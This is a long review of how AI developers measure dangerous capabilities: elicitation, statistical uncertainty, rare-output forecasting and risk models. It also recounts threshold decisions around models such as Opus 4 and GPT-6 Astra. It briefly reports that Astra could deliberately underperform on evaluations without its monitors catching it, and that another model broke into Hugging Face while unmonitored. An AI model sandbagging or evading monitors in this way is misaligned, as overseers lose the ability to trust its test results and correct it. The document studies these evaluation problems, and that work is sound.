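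*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 version, argues that developers need an upper bound on a model's capability, while test results give only a lower bound. It says developers should therefore add a conservative estimate of the gain from better elicitation. OpenAI's framework says that the company takes the uncertainty into account but gives no such margin. The review also says that OpenAI ignored a promise in the previous framework to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The gpt-oss study tested such versions of one model four months later.

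AISI varies its elicitation effort according to the attacker it has in mind. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A result from a complex system of several cooperating agents may therefore be poor evidence of what an amateur could do. AISI's checklist for researchers includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures and reporting both the techniques that worked and those that didn't.

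The most detailed public procedure is a set of guidelines from METR (2024), which aims to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator first gives the model basic training and good tools, then improves its performance on a set of practice tasks. A separate set of test tasks provides the final score. METR sorts the failures that remain by how easily someone could fix them:

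- Spurious failures have little to do with ability. Examples are refusals, software bugs and submitting an answer without checking it when there is plenty of budget left. The evaluator corrects these even in the final test, or simply counts the run as a success.
- Real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the practice tasks but leaves any that appear in the final test.
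- Tradeoffs are failures with an easy fix that could cause problems elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, for example, but checking less could hurt it on other tasks. The evaluator can either correct these in the final test or address them only in practice.

The evaluator can stop practising after dealing with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. The evaluator then explains each failed run and declares that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any safety margin is sufficient. METR suggests checking these declarations later by asking another team to do better and by comparing projected performance with what the model eventually achieves.

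METR estimates that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. The result depends heavily on how the team classifies failures. The team may overestimate the model if it counts a refusal as a success, since the model might have failed the task anyway, and it will underestimate the model if it mistakes a fixable failure for a real one. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

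### How much effort is enough

More elicitation brings test results closer to a model's actual capability but makes the test more hazardous, as the incidents of 2026 showed. To estimate the worst case for gpt-oss, OpenAI had to create more dangerous versions of it, which it then kept private.

Elicitation research can also advance the technology it is meant to assess. One contributor to the online discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* says evaluators must either miss important capabilities and create false confidence, or do public work that makes models more capable. Another participant doubts that better scaffolds would improve scores on a standard software benchmark by more than a new generation of models does. If that participant is right, evaluators miss less by stopping early, at least on that kind of task. OpenAI dealt with the problem in the gpt-oss study by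 publishing only a high-level account of its methods.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that current methods cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capability, no matter how much effort evaluators put in. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance, and a model might pick up a missing skill from information it receives while working.

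The paper concedes that, to assess misuse, evaluators need to find only what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it can do. Evaluators may be able to outdo amateurs, especially if they can use fine-tuning and versions without safety training that attackers can't obtain. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and it may never exist against a government with its own experts. The paper says current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important threats or capabilities.

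The review of OpenAI's framework recommends adding a margin, which is reasonable, but someone still has to decide how large it should be. METR's improvements to a trained model added 8 points, while Naptime's scaffold added 66 on the first attempt. An 8-point margin would have missed most of Naptime's gain, but a margin large enough to cover it would put many harmless models over a threshold. A developer can more plausibly claim that a particular kind of attacker, with a stated budget and the methods known today, could not get a model past the threshold. That claim doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

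## Putting numbers on the uncertainty

Even after a developer has drawn out its model's best performance, it has only an estimate of the model's capability. Some of the uncertainty is sampling error from running a limited number of tasks a limited number of times. Some is predictive uncertainty, which is doubt about whether success on the test predicts success at the dangerous task. The threshold may also be worded too vaguely to determine which models have reached it.

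Statistics can measure sampling error and show how much more testing would reduce it. They can reduce predictive uncertainty only with data on both the test and the dangerous outcome, and such data are rare. More data can't reduce vagueness, because test results can't determine what a word such as "significant" should mean. An interval around a score therefore usually covers only sampling error and leaves out any bias from weak elicitation.

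### The error in a success rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary between draws. If a model answers a fraction $\bar{s}$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}},$$

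and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving its width takes four times as many questions.

The formula works badly for small samples. Claude Mythos Preview finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, for which the formula gives an interval of 2% to 58%, while an exact calculation gives 7% to 65%. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 runs. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally capable.

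A comparison between two models is more precise when both attempt the same questions. Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for every model. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third without any extra testing. This could help a developer show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one.

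### Related questions and repeated runs

Questions are often not independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, consists of 250 problems that each appear in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} d_{ci}\,d_{cj}.$$

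Here $d_{ci}$ is how far the score on question $i$ in group $c$ is above or below the average score, and the sum runs over every pair of questions in the same group. The added term is large when scores within a group tend to be above or below the average together. With results from Anthropic models, the correction raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

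Dangerous-capability tests are likely to have the same problem. The tasks within each RepliBench family, for instance, call for similar skills.

Repeated runs of one task are also related. If a model attempts each of $n$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the model's true success rate on a task and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of that task. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds. To go further, the evaluator needs more tasks.

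GPT-6.2 Astra solved "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest cyber range, in 12 of 12 runs, which puts a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit of 78% on its success rate there. But all twelve runs were on one network, so they don't measure how much the rate would vary between networks.

### When every attempt fails

Developers who want to rule out a capability often have a score of zero. The ordinary formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to ask how high the success rate could be before a complete run of failures became implausible. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

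$$p_{U} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 0 successes in 20 independent attempts,

$$p_{U} = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139,$$

or about 14%. For larger samples the limit is close to $3/n$, and it takes 299 straight failures to bring it below 1%.

A limit of 14% is not very reassuring, because an attacker with that success rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The limit also holds only if the attempts are independent. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, gave AI agents 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with ten attempts at each, and found that on most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time. If an evaluator's 20 failures came from ten attempts at each of two such tasks, they amount to little more than two observations. With no successes in two observations, the upper limit on the share of similar tasks that the model can do is 78%.

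### A hierarchical model for few tasks

Luettgau and colleagues at AISI built their statistical framework for data of this kind. They see Miller's error bars as a starting point, but object that such methods need roughly 20 to 30 data points in each group, while running a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. They propose a hierarchical Bayesian model instead. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes what values the analyst considers plausible beforehand, and updates it with the results. A hierarchical model estimates the success rates of tasks, groups of tasks and models together, so that results on one task inform the estimates for similar tasks. This sharing, called partial pooling, pulls a task's estimate away from its own results and toward its group's average, more strongly when the task has few runs.

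Suppose a model passes $y_t$ of its $K_t$ runs on task $t$. In simplified form, the version that Luettgau and colleagues recommend for agents is

$$y_t \sim \text{Binomial}(K_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(\varphi p_t,\ \varphi(1-p_t)\big).$$

Each task has its own success rate $\theta_t$. The expected rate $p_t$ depends on the model, the task's difficulty and how much reasoning the model is allowed to do. When $\varphi$ is small, the individual rates cluster near 0 and 1, as they did on GAIA. This version fitted the GAIA results better than one without separate rates for each task.

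When there are few tasks and repeated runs, the analysis helps mainly by separating variation between runs from variation between tasks. Ten more runs of one task make the estimate for that task more precise but do little for the estimate across all tasks. The analysis also produces a full distribution, so a developer can calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds some limit. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% limit, where simply comparing the score with the limit would treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. The probability that the true rate exceeds 25% would be almost the same for both scores.

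Bayesian methods require the analyst to choose a prior, and critics object that this choice is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues fairly reply that the analyst has to state the prior openly, so others can challenge it, and they recommend checking what results it implies before using any data. The choice matters most when data are scarce. In one of their examples, the prior gave a 95% chance that the standard deviation between two subject areas, coding and reasoning, was below 0.2 units on the log-odds scale, but the estimates for the two areas were about 1.8 units apart. The data overrode the prior because there were thousands of answers, and a dozen might not have been enough.

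Partial pooling can also understate danger in safety testing. If a model unexpectedly succeeds at one dangerous task but fails at similar ones, partial pooling pulls the estimate for that task towards the others. This is sensible if the success was luck, but misleading if the model has an isolated skill.

Luettgau and colleagues treat two models' performance as equivalent when the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule needs particular care because less testing can make it easier to conclude that a new model is no more capable. A developer that tests the new model only a few times will get a wide interval, which could easily contain the narrow interval of an older, safe model.

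Llewellyn and Gray also use a hierarchical Bayesian model in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, but they use software to identify which test prompts are related. They report that this reduced the average error of the performance estimates by between 4% and 73% on tests of resistance to attack.

### How often reports give intervals

Luettgau and colleagues say that most AI evaluation reports give only point estimates, and Miller made a similar complaint in 2024. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still describes the lack of any measure of uncertainty as part of usual practice. These judgements are about AI evaluation in general. It is harder to say how often system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give uncertainty intervals for threshold tests.

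Some reports on dangerous capabilities include estimates of uncertainty. Anthropic reported a margin of error of 13 points for the scores in its uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI noted in its study of gpt-oss that a gain on cybersecurity exercises was within the margin of error. METR publishes confidence intervals with its time-horizon estimates.

When a report gives the number of attempts and successes, readers can calculate an interval themselves, provided they know which runs the evaluator counted. GPT-6 Astra scored 11 out of 11 on "Zero Energy", but that count excludes unfinished runs. If some of the unfinished runs would have failed, the 76% lower limit calculated from this count is too high.

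Developers already have the mathematics they need. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library for these calculations and notes that every method in it is decades old. It also warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. But better tools may not change decisions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* asks whether people would ignore uncertainty even if they had reliable figures for it. It also warns against calculating intervals directly from AI graders' raw scores, which leaves out the graders' mistakes. This is a concern for tests that rely on AI graders, such as AISI's troubleshooting tests.

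### Forecasting rare outputs

A test with a thousand questions will probably miss an output that appears once in a million uses, but a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast such outputs from a much smaller sample.

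The researchers measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. A model that almost always refuses a request may still comply once in a thousand tries, so $p$ is informative even when every answer in an ordinary test is a refusal. The researchers estimate $p$ by sampling many answers or, with less compute, by reading off the probability the model assigns to one particular answer.

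Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the scores are high enough. The researchers fit that line and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, the straight line is equivalent to

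$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-k},$$

where the fit determines $A$ and $k$. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores used a curve of the same form, with training compute in place of the number of queries.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of several kinds of harmful request, made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

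The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This matters because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information as a success, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts 75% of the time.

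The forecasts can fail for several reasons. With only ten points, a different test sample may give a different line, and the sample may not reach far enough into the tail for the points to fall on a straight line. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, but an attacker will change approach after each failure. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion would take six. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk more efficiently before making a similar forecast for unseen queries, but it still requires test queries that resemble real use.

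The method suits single answers much better than long tasks. The smaller experiment used at least a million answers, 100 or more for each of 10,000 queries. A million full-length runs of "The Last Ones" would have cost about $85 million with Claude Opus 4.6. The forecasts also mainly estimate how often a model will do something it can already do, so they are more useful for predicting whether it will keep refusing than for judging whether it has reached a capability threshold.

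### From test scores to estimated harm

Even a perfectly measured score does not say how much harm a model would cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to bridge that gap with a method that they published in December 2025 at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The analyst chooses specific scenarios, breaks each into parts and estimates the harm without AI. The analyst then picks benchmarks that bear on each part, asks experts how the estimates would change for a model that reached a given level on those benchmarks, and combines the answers. For cyber attacks, the expected harm in a year is

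$$H = N \times F \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $F$ the number of attempts each makes, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. $P$ is itself a product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack.

Each expert estimates what these quantities would be for criminals who had a model that could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. For each quantity, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges, using one expert at a time, to produce a distribution of total harm.

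*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. Nine human experts gave estimates for one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the expected harm.

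The estimates varied widely. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups mostly agreed on the chances of success at each stage but disagreed on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts also disagreed more with one another about these quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder, and a developer approaching a threshold most needs an answer for the harder tasks. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third its size.

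In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very harmful outcomes and so lowered the average.

A figure in dollars looks far more precise than the expert opinions behind it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to the number or success of real attacks, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In their methodology paper, they add that if their risk model explicitly included the chance that a test had understated an AI system's ability, this factor would outweigh all the others. Simulating thousands of draws doesn't solve these problems, because it only carries the experts' uncertainty into the final figure.

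The benchmarks can also become outdated quickly. When Murray and colleagues did their study, the best model solved 55% of Cybench, so they treated an AI system that could solve all of it as a future case. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of it with repeated attempts. A scale that ends at solving all of Cybench can't distinguish Opus 4.6 from the much stronger models that followed.

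Supporters can point out that the alternative also relies on expert judgement, less of which is written down. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, argues that first attempts must rely heavily on experts because many AI risks have no precedent, and notes that the US nuclear regulator uses similar methods. Written estimates at least show where experts disagree, and later events can prove the estimates wrong. That is a good reason to build these risk models and use them to decide what to test next, but it doesn't make them reliable enough to show that an AI model falls below a threshold.

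### Vagueness in the threshold

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and develop new attacks on them without a human directing each step. AISI could run "Zero Energy" a thousand times and estimate Astra's success rate on it to within about three percentage points, but that estimate wouldn't determine how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they have to be.

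A developer can remove some of this vagueness by choosing a number before the test, as Amazon did with its standard for material uplift and Anthropic did with its limit of 1.8 errors in a laboratory protocol. Anyone can then check whether a model has passed the limit and calculate the sampling error in the usual way. But the developer also has to show that the danger begins at the chosen number, so much of the threshold's vagueness becomes uncertainty about what the test predicts.

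## What developers decided when a model was near a threshold

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards, even when the test scores are uncertain and the threshold is vague. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that might have reached a biology threshold. Neither company could determine whether its model had reached the threshold, but both added stronger safeguards anyway. OpenAI was in the same position with Astra in August 2026, but later showed that the model had crossed the threshold.

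### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had not applied to any earlier model. They are mainly meant to keep people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

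When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In the trial of written attack plans, Opus 4 then came close to Anthropic's limit for relative uplift. Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitely passed the threshold, but that it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under its policy at the time, being unable to rule it out was enough to require the safeguards.

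OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February, the system card for its deep research tool had described OpenAI's models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI later said that in June it had set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and extra security.

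Later evidence did not settle whether either model was over its threshold. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices used models from both companies, including Opus 4, but too few participants finished the core tasks for it to show much either way. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's biological safeguards by citing concerning results in uplift trials and possible attempts at weapons misuse that Anthropic had blocked (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His statement is a good argument for having safeguards, but it is about Anthropic's models in general, not Opus 4 specifically.

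Treating a model as dangerous protects people only if the safeguards work. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, so it had less protection during that time than it thought. It then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

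Google DeepMind used two thresholds, so it could report that a model was close to a dangerous capability level without treating it as dangerous. In spring 2025, it reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity CCL, but not the CCL itself. Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place. In November, it came to the same conclusion about a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro.

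The alert stayed on for about half a year without a model reaching the CCL. Google may have set the alert well below the CCL, or the remaining capabilities may have been harder for models to gain than it expected. Outsiders can't tell which, because the alert is either on or off, and it was on for both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

After a steep rise in its models' capture-the-flag scores, OpenAI warned in December 2025 that future models could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, this would include helping with sophisticated intrusions. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

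Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the higher threshold, Critical. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI gave no scores in the announcement, saying only that the preliminary results, together with expert assessments, were too strong to rule out Critical.

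OpenAI acted without waiting to resolve the doubt. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, added encryption and other protections for the model's weights, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still paused, and that the company was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

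Constantin reports that OpenAI had already underestimated one model that summer, the one that broke into Hugging Face. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave this as the reason it was not monitoring the model. The incident did not involve Astra, but it showed how a developer that estimates a model is safely far from a threshold can skip the precautions that would limit the damage if the estimate is wrong.

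On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, beginning with a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop working exploits for known flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, which occurs when a test's answers appear in a model's training data.

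The company therefore built a newer internal test from 20 serious flaws in one widely used browser component that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. This was better evidence than the perfect score, because recent flaws are less likely to appear in training data. But 20 flaws in one component are a narrow sample, and knowing that Astra was stronger than Sol doesn't establish where the Critical threshold is.

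During the same test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Contamination is unlikely to explain this, since nobody had published a description of the flaws for the model to memorise. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws and developed working exploits from them.

OpenAI based its decision on a demonstration of the capability, not on an estimate of how far Astra was from the threshold. A demonstration avoids most of the problems with stand-in tests, because nobody has to argue that success on one task predicts success on another. But it is possible only once the model has the capability. It also left the testers with two working exploits for real software, and OpenAI had to begin disclosing the flaws to the software's maintainers.

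The published evidence falls a little short of the definition of Critical. The first route to Critical requires exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, whereas OpenAI described results on a browser, an operating system and one browser component. It did not say which of the two routes Astra had met. OpenAI wrote in its summary that Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than the definition's "without human intervention". OpenAI may have had evidence that it did not publish, and it resolved any remaining doubt on the side of caution. AISI's results on "Zero Energy" in December supported OpenAI's finding.

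OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Its framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI believed they did. OpenAI initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with plans for a wider programme for defenders. In tests using requests for prohibited help with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every such request, OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring.

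OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. But developers can rule out a capability only if they are confident that a model's failures are genuine. One way to check is to read the model's reasoning, and this check is weaker for Astra than it was for Sol.

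### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, it would add the necessary safeguards and use its test results to persuade other developers and governments to act too. In February 2026, it said this had mostly not worked because its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it was still substantially uncertain whether they had passed them.

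Anthropic called this position a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models knew enough to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not strongly show that the risk was high, either. The company had looked for more evidence, including by supporting an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous.

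Anthropic could manage the uncertainty internally by applying ASL-3 as a precaution, and it found the costs reasonable. But it could not show that the danger existed, so other companies had little reason to do the same. Governments were more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety rules. The next levels of safeguards were also likely to be much more expensive. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, is not currently possible.

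Precaution is therefore workable for a developer unsure how close its model is to a threshold only while the developer can put the required safeguards in place. If the next threshold required measures that no company could take alone, a developer unsure whether its model had reached it would have to stop work because of a danger it couldn't demonstrate, or argue that the danger wasn't there.

Anthropic changed its policy before it had to make that choice. The February 2026 version still lists capability thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for known chemical and biological weapons, but most of the stronger measures are now recommendations. Instead of setting fixed consequences, the company publishes Risk Reports that describe its models'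 capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place. The reports also assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it.

### Arguments over the change

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, set out both sides in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable, and the new one removed that language. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of serious danger because it is costly. A report that admits high risk but defends the release would not get the same reaction.

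Williams and Freund viewed the new policy more favorably after studying it more closely. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would set off expensive measures or a pause. From its second version on, it also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. The first version had made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit the constraints than to retain a promise the company would not carry out. They also value the Risk Reports for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally.

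A heavy penalty for crossing a threshold gives a developer whose model is near it a reason to make every choice, such as which tests to use and how to read an unclear result, in favor of finding that the model hasn't crossed. Lowering the penalty should help developers estimate more honestly, but it also makes the estimates less useful because less depends on them.

Mowshowitz recounts an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic outside Anthropic. Calvin counts the new policy among the signs that Anthropic is drifting from its mission, because the policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can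 make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

The value of the reports depends on whether outsiders can check them. They do contain admissions that a company would rather not make. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses one, that unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. But Anthropic generally chooses what to redact and judges its own progress. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Thresholds with tests attached were at least an attempt to make such claims.

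### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic then had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Claude Opus 4.6 did well enough on the company's tests that they could no longer rule out this ability, and the company was relying on a survey of its staff. Anthropic's new policy dropped the lower threshold and kept a version of the higher one, which was a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

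Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if progress runs at twice its earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that in such a case AI might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

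METR reviewed the evidence four times. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. The tests could no longer rule that capability out, so METR relied on the poor choices it had seen the model make in an open-ended research task, on results that looked roughly in line with the existing trend, and on what Anthropic told it.

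In its second Risk Report, in August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", though the conclusion was less certain because its best task-based tests had saturated. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

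Of these cases, this one comes closest to measuring the distance from a threshold, but the measurement is too imprecise to use. A reading of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, and the uncertainty in METR's own estimate of the speed-up is many times larger than that. Anthropic had some reason for its public wording, since it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Readers would still have learned more from "about two", as METR suggested.

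METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the public did not learn of it for almost four months, and most of the evidence is still secret. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up their own work.

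### Low risk because of limited ability

The August report also raised Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk, the risk that its models would do serious harm by pursuing goals of their own, to "low". Ten months earlier, in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern the models' alignment and the chance that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

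In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

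The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers' agreement therefore gives the rating limited support, and their criticisms carry more weight because they had seen the fuller version.

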